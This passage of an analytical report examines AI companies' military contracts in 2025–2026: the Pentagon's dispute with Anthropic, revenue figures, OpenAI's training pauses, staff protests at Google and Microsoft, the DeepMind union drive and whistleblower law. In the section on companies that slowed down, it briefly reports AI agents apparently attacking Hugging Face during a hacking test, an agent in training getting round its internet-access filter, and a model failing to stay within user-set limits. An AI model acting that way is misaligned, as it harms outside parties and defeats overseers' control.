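A company's reticence about a change is weak evidence that it is insincere, since it may believe in the change and still want to avoid a dispute with its staff. Commercial interests can also alter what people sincerely believe. An executive who spends a year hearing about large military contracts may come to find the arguments for them more convincing.

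None of these explanations accounts very well for the Pentagon's 2025 cut to its own testing office. The Pentagon is the buyer, so rivalry among suppliers did not force the cut. Rivalry with China might have, and Hegseth's later memorandum listed testing among the possible obstacles to speed, but the reason he gave for the cut was largely about cost.

### What the money suggests

Each company's Pentagon contract has a ceiling of $200 million, about 0.6% of the roughly $33 billion in revenue Anthropic has reported so far for 2026. Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, based on the prospectus for Anthropic's stock listing, reports that Anthropic's government contracts together bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue.

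By November, Anthropic was claiming that its exclusion had cost it billions in missed business. No court has assessed that figure, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would be 15 times the ceiling of the contract.

Anthropic had reason to estimate its losses high because it was suing the government. The warnings in its prospectus also deserve some caution, because companies about to sell shares list every risk they can think of to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and says customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. But even if the real loss were a tenth of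 $3 billion, it would still exceed everything the company could have earned from the Pentagon contract.

In the terms of the invented game, the penalty on a lone holdout was larger than its share of the business. Contract revenue is therefore a poor explanation of why a company as large as Google or OpenAI would drop a limit. Better explanations are fear of what the government could do to the rest of its business and hope of a lasting position inside government. Contract revenue matters much more to small defence companies, such as the ten start-ups that cut back their use of Claude within days of the ban.

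The government can also hurt a supplier in ways unrelated to procurement. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mint, Anthropic disabled both for all customers to ensure compliance. The department lifted the restrictions within weeks. The official concern was national security, and no public evidence links the restrictions to the Pentagon dispute. Still, another supplier deciding whether to defy the Pentagon would notice how quickly one department had taken a company's best products off the market.

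### Companies that slowed down or held out

Competition does not always destroy safeguards. OpenAI stopped training its newest models more than once in 2026, even though it was racing its competitors. In July it discovered that a group of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 18 August it said that it had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not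 reliably stay within the limits set by its users in internal tests.

These decisions delayed OpenAI, and no law required them. They are good evidence that a leading company can put safety ahead of a release date. But they followed a public attack on another business, while regulators and Congress were paying attention, so going ahead could also have hurt OpenAI. Agents that break out of their limits endanger the company that runs them. Limits on domestic surveillance protect people who may never learn they were monitored, and who could not take their business elsewhere if they did. Self-interest therefore gives a company more reason to keep its agents contained than to keep limits on surveillance.

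Anthropic is the other important counter-example, and evidence that a company can keep a red line and prosper. It refused the Pentagon's terms and lost its place in the government, but Adevărul reports that its stock market listing on 19 November raised a record $81.3 billion. The offer price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day.

It is harder to say that Anthropic prospered because of the red line, since most of its customers presumably buy Claude for how well it works. The company might have grown faster without the exclusion, and the court order in California limited the damage. A rival with a weaker product could not count on the same result. Trust might outweigh the lost business for Anthropic but not for a company with fewer customers, in which case the two would be right to make different choices.

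The listing adds pressure from investors, who want growth and may see little value in a limit that angers a government. Anthropic is partly protected because its founders hold a majority of the votes on most matters, and a trust with a public-interest purpose chooses four of its seven directors. This arrangement can stop shareholders from forcing the company to drop a safeguard, but it does not address pressure from customers or officials.

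Over the year, Anthropic also acted like a company that will keep a limit only if others do. In February it gave up its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors did, and by September Amodei was calling on the whole industry to slow down. These positions are consistent if the company objected only to stopping alone. They also suit a leading company, which has the most to gain from a collective slowdown that preserves its lead.

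Gan's model gives a reason to distinguish stopping alone from stopping together. In the model, three competing laboratories get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the benefit is much smaller. Gan took the 18-month and 75% figures from another group's scenario and set the strength of competition to match that speed. The numbers therefore illustrate the argument and do not measure how strongly real companies compete.

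Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. In the model, the accord does not slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. The audits could still reduce risk by making companies work harder on safety.

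Auditors can check whether a supplier keeps the limits it has set on military use of its AI, but the supplier can still win business by choosing weaker limits. If Congress imposed the same limits on every military contract, suppliers could no longer win business by weakening them, and the Pentagon could no longer punish one company for insisting on them.

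## What internal dissent has changed

Customers and competitors have mostly pushed AI suppliers to loosen their limits on military use. Some of the suppliers' employees have pushed the other way, with petitions, protests, resignations and a union drive. Their biggest victory, at Google in 2018, lasted less than seven years.

### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. When Google's staff learned in early 2018 that the company was supplying software for it, about 4,000 of them signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build technology for war. About a dozen people resigned.

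In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google let the contract run out instead of cancelling it, so accounts differ on when it left. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* gives 2019, while others give 2018, the year of the decision. The staff got less than they asked for, because Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

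The pledge did influence later decisions. In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles. Google also lacked some required certifications, so it might not have won anyway.

The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies. Palantir took over much of the work and built the Maven Smart System, which the military used against Iran. The protest kept Google out of this work for years but did not stop the Pentagon from getting the software. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it agreed to supply its models for classified military work.

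### Protests over work for Israel

Google's staff had much less success with Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that Google and Amazon signed with the Israeli government in 2021. On 16 April 2024, workers held sit-ins at Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. Google dismissed about 28 people that week and more soon afterwards. HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* traces the often-quoted total of about 50 to the protest group No Tech for Apartheid. Google said everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruption inside its buildings, while some of the workers said many of those dismissed had never entered the offices.

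The contract continued. Google says the work is not directed at sensitive military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. According to HR NEWS, Time magazine, which saw a draft contract with Israel's defence ministry in 2024, found no evidence that the ministry was using Google's cloud for targeting. Even a manager who agreed with the protesters would have had little room to act. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract bars both companies from shutting down their services in Israel or denying them to particular government bodies.

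Microsoft had more freedom. In August 2025, The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft ordered an outside review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

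Some employees had been campaigning for Microsoft to end all its work for the Israeli military. A few had occupied Smith's office that August, and Microsoft had dismissed several protesters. The employees won only part of what they wanted, since the company kept its other Israeli contracts. The Guardian reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, so the surveillance may have continued.

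The protests' contribution is hard to judge because Smith credited The Guardian's reporting. Microsoft's terms already forbade mass surveillance of civilians, and the report gave managers a specific breach to look for, so they could present the decision as enforcing a company rule. Google's managers could not easily have done the same, because Nimbus runs under specially adjusted terms rather than Google's standard ones.

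### Protests over the Pentagon's demands

In late February 2026, as Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's demand, Google and OpenAI employees began signing a joint letter against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Clubic's French article *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent* reports nearly 1,000 signatories and dates the letter to March, when people were probably still signing it.

OpenAI added its wording on surveillance on 2 March, but Google later agreed to weaker terms. The letter may have helped to persuade OpenAI, but the company also faced a public backlash, and their effects are impossible to separate.

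Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on hardware for OpenAI's robotics team, resigned a few days after the amendment. Some early reports wrongly called her the team's head. The error matters because a department head's resignation would suggest a split among OpenAI's senior managers.

Her complaint was mainly about process. She accepted that AI has a role in national security, but thought that surveillance of Americans without a judge's oversight, and weapons that kill without a person's authorisation, deserved more deliberation than they had received. She also thought OpenAI had rushed out the announcement before defining the safeguards, and Altman had already conceded that it looked sloppy. OpenAI replied that its agreement allowed responsible national security work and made its red lines clear. No publicly known change to the contract followed her resignation.

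More than 600 Google employees wrote to Pichai in late April, asking him to keep the company's AI out of classified military operations. Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 April, as news of the letter broke. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that Google was proud to support national security, and repeated its position on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Reports differ on who signed this letter. Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* attributes all 600 signatures to Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. But its source, Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, describes opposition across Google, as does Fortune (2026). The figure therefore probably refers to more than 600 people from across Google, some of them at DeepMind.

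The letter's 600 signatures represent a much smaller share of the workforce than the Maven petition's 4,000 did in 2018. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees at the time of the petition, so almost 5% of them signed. It now has roughly 190,000, so 600 signatures represent about 0.3%. The fall may mean that fewer people object, but it could also mean that the letter circulated for less time or that more people were afraid to sign.

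### The resignations at Google

René Mayrhofer, who worked on Android security at Google, sent colleagues a farewell note on 18 May. His departure became widely known in June, when he published a version of the note. TechSpot calls him a principal software engineer, but he writes in *Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell* (Mayrhofer, 2026) that Google hired him in 2017 as director of Android platform security.

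Mayrhofer is a pacifist and had long ago decided not to contribute to offensive military work. He rejected much more of the work itself than Kalinowski did, but both believed that their employers had made serious moral decisions without enough discussion. "None of this is being debated or communicated within the company," Mayrhofer wrote of Google, according to People Matters' *Google security director resigns, says company has 'abandoned its moral compass'*.

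Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, tried for over a year to change the company from inside. Her project used AI to route electricity more efficiently. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Nimbus and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles on internal channels. She told Breese that the company deleted the ones that contained the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

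In February 2026 Liguori helped organise a demonstration outside the office, and in April she signed the letter to Pichai. She stopped working the day after Google announced its Pentagon agreement, using sick leave and holiday, she told Biddle (*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). By the time she formally resigned on 20 October, she had concluded that petitions were not enough and that staff should have gone on strike.

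Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, had left DeepMind earlier that month. He doubted that Google could adequately monitor how the military used its technology on classified systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. His objection is more specific than Liguori's, and someone who supports defence work could share it.

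Google responded to the resignations in general terms. In Paul (2026), *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*, a spokesperson says the company checks public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation.

Liguori and Kirsch did win a change, but it concerned their employment contracts, not the military ones. DeepMind's British contracts contained a clause that barred staff for life from criticising Google. Kirsch complained about it in September in a formal disclosure under whistleblowing law, and says nothing changed. On 21 October he published the clause, and Liguori described it to the BBC. Nine days later, a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce it against people who leave.

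IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google has also stopped including the ban on criticism by former employees in contracts for new staff, but existing contracts still contain it. A promise not to enforce a clause protects staff less than deleting it would, because a later executive could break the promise. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December Google was considering changes to existing contracts as well.

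The change could still make later protests easier. Liguori told Breese that she had been prepared to be fired, but that the risk of being sued by one of the world's richest companies was different.

### The union drive at DeepMind

Other DeepMind staff in London are trying to form a union. In a vote announced in early May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted by 98% to seek recognition from Google, jointly with another union, Unite. Support across the whole office is unclear because the CWU has not published its membership there. In an office of 1,000 where every member voted, 98% would be about one in ten staff if the union had 100 members, but a clear majority if it had 600. Google told Fortune there had been "no vote to unionise", which was accurate because staff outside the union had not voted.

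The unions gave Google ten working days to recognise them or agree to mediation. By 20 May the company had declined voluntary recognition and offered talks through Acas, a public conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) led with the rejection, while the Communication Workers Union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) led with the talks. The offer opened a negotiation period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend.

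The talks failed, and on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, which can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, quotes a CWU official who accused management of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff who did and did not want a union.

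The committee must first confirm that the unions have enough support for a ballot. No ballot had taken place by 1 December, and no date was public, although Steinhorn wrote that staff would vote "soon". She says the unions would represent 1,200 employees, while earlier reports said about 1,000. The unions will win if more people vote yes than no, and the organisers hope more than half of the office will vote.

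They have four main demands:

- Google should stop supplying AI to the US and Israeli militaries.
- It should restore the pledge on weapons and surveillance that it deleted in 2025.
- It should create an independent body to oversee ethics.
- Each employee should have the right to refuse to contribute to a project on moral grounds.

Granting the right to refuse would cost Google the least, because the company could keep every contract and assign other people to the work. It would also give engineers a job protection that their professional codes do not provide.

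It is hard to decide what counts as contributing. An engineer who adapts Gemini, Google's main model, for military planners clearly works on a military project. One who improves Gemini's reasoning contributes to everything its customers do with it, including work on classified networks that she will never hear about. If the right covered her, much of the staff could refuse their main work, but if it did not, it would protect few people at DeepMind. It would also not have met Liguori's objection, because she worked on electricity grids and did not want to work for a military supplier at all.

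British law lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions, but in 2014 the UK Supreme Court decided that this right covers only direct participation, not supervising or arranging the work of others. A similar rule at Google would protect someone asked to fit a model to a targeting system, but probably not someone who built the model.

Winning the ballot would not secure any of the four demands. DeepMind's management argues that employees may negotiate only over matters such as holiday and hours, not over which contracts the company accepts. Management is largely right about what the law would require it to discuss, because compulsory recognition normally covers pay, hours and holidays. Google could choose to negotiate about the rest, and staff could press it to do so by withholding work. They have discussed "research strikes", in which they would stop work likely to improve Gemini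 significantly.

### Staff who support defence work

The protesters do not speak for everyone at these companies. Liguori herself said many colleagues accept that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. She described broad agreement at DeepMind with the two limits Anthropic set, but much more debate about military AI in general. Her account is fairly credible because it does not help her campaign, though it is one person's impression.

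If she is right, a letter defending those two limits could attract far more support than a demand to end all military work. The joint letter of February did draw more signatures than the April letter against classified work, but this is weak evidence because the joint letter was open to the staff of two companies.

An engineer who believes that AI will protect soldiers or deter an attack can reasonably object to colleagues who try to stop the whole company from supplying it. An individual right to refuse answers that objection better than cancelling the contracts would, because supporters can still do the work. About 0.3% of the workforce signed the April letter, too few to give Pichai a mandate to turn the Pentagon down, but the others' silence did not show that they supported the contract. The London ballot won't directly measure support for military work either, because it is about a union.

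### What the law protects

British law voids any term in an employment contract that tries to prevent a "protected disclosure". To qualify, the employee must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime, a breach of another legal duty or a danger to health and safety. The lifetime ban on criticism therefore could not lawfully have stopped a DeepMind engineer from making such a disclosure. But according to Kirsch, the ban contained no exemption for protected disclosures. An employee who does not know the law may well obey a term that a court would not enforce.

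The protection is also much narrower than the reasons people gave for leaving. Liguori's belief that racing to deploy AI agents will do more harm than good is an opinion about a company's strategy, not evidence of a legal breach. A contract that allows "any lawful use" makes this problem worse, because a use that someone considers deeply wrong may still be legal.

American law has a similar gap. The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, with or without a union, who act together for "mutual aid or protection". In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that this can include political advocacy related to their interests as employees. A campaign for a right to refuse work fits that test better than a demand to end a contract with a foreign government. Workers who occupy an employer's offices can lose the act's protection. HR NEWS reports that the people Google dismissed in 2024 filed a complaint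 under the act, and that no outcome is public.

Federal whistleblower protection for defence contractors' staff also covers employees of AI companies with Pentagon contracts. It would do much more for an engineer who reports a skipped test than for one who thinks her company should not build the weapon.

Since January 2026, a newer California law written for AI has protected employees responsible for managing serious safety risks at the largest AI developers, if they report a danger of catastrophe or a violation of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activities of the federal government, so it offers little protection to someone worried about how the Pentagon lawfully uses a model.

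A bill that US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would extend protection to AI workers across the country. As introduced, it covers reports of security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law and certain dangers to public safety, public health or national security. An engineer might use the last category to report an unreliable weapon, but the bill would not give her a right to refuse the work.

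### Why some protests achieved more

| Protest | Main aim | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End the contract and all work on war technology | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge that lasted until 2025 |
| Google sit-ins, 2024 | End Project Nimbus | No change to the contract; Google dismissed at least 28 people |
| Microsoft campaign, to September 2025 | End all work for the Israeli military | Microsoft disabled some services for one unit |
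| Joint letter, February 2026 | Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | OpenAI improved one clause, perhaps for other reasons; Google later signed weaker terms |
| Kalinowski, March 2026 | More deliberation about safeguards | A statement from OpenAI |
| Google letter, April 2026 | No classified military work | A statement from Google, which signed anyway |
| Mayrhofer, May and June 2026 | To take no part in offensive military work | No known change |
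| Liguori and Kirsch, October 2026 | End or better control military work; allow criticism of Google | Google stopped enforcing the ban on criticism by former staff |
| DeepMind union drive, from May 2026 | End military work and win a right to refuse it | Talks, then an application for a ballot |

Publicity probably helped in some of these cases. The best evidence is the clause on criticism, because Google kept it after Kirsch complained privately but backed down within days of the press reports. Microsoft also acted after a newspaper investigation. But the April letter received plenty of coverage and Google still signed, so publicity was not enough when the company had more to lose.

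How much a company would lose by conceding may explain more. Google lost nothing by letting former staff criticise it, and Microsoft withdrew only some services from one unit. The original Maven contract was worth about $9 million, a trivial sum for Google, though managers hoped much larger contracts would follow. By April 2026, however, Google risked a punishment like Anthropic's if it refused the Pentagon.

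Scarce skills ought to give AI researchers more influence than most employees. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing staff and has not had layoffs in years. Her sources support the union, so they have an interest in sounding powerful. But their argument is plausible, because new models appear so quickly that it is difficult to train a replacement. Scarcity gives researchers the most influence when they withhold their work together, because one engineer leaving a team that works on electricity grids does not interrupt the supply of Gemini to the Pentagon.

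Jobs outside the top laboratories have become less secure, so an engineer who could have found another job within weeks in 2018 may now hesitate to sign a letter. Neves (2026), in *Diretor deixa Google em protesto contra acordo de IA com o Pentágono*, cites experts who think that layoffs across the industry, changes in company culture and the race to lead in AI have reduced employees' influence since 2018.

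Dismissals can spread a protest, though they could also frighten staff. Liguori first learned about Nimbus when Google fired the American protesters in 2024. The London office had no movement of its own then, but within two years she was helping to organise one.

Nine cases cannot show which of these explanations is right. Publicity, easy concessions, scarce skills, a weak job market and recent dismissals can each be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and the nine cases cover only a few. Seven of the cases involve Google, where each protest influenced the next.

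The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. If an engineer privately persuades her manager to drop a bid for a targeting contract, neither has much reason to tell a reporter. Executives may also avoid a contract because they expect a revolt, which leaves no protest to count. Many failed complaints presumably stay private too, particularly those made by people whose contracts forbid them to criticise their employer. Internal dissent could therefore be much more or much less effective than it appears from the public record.
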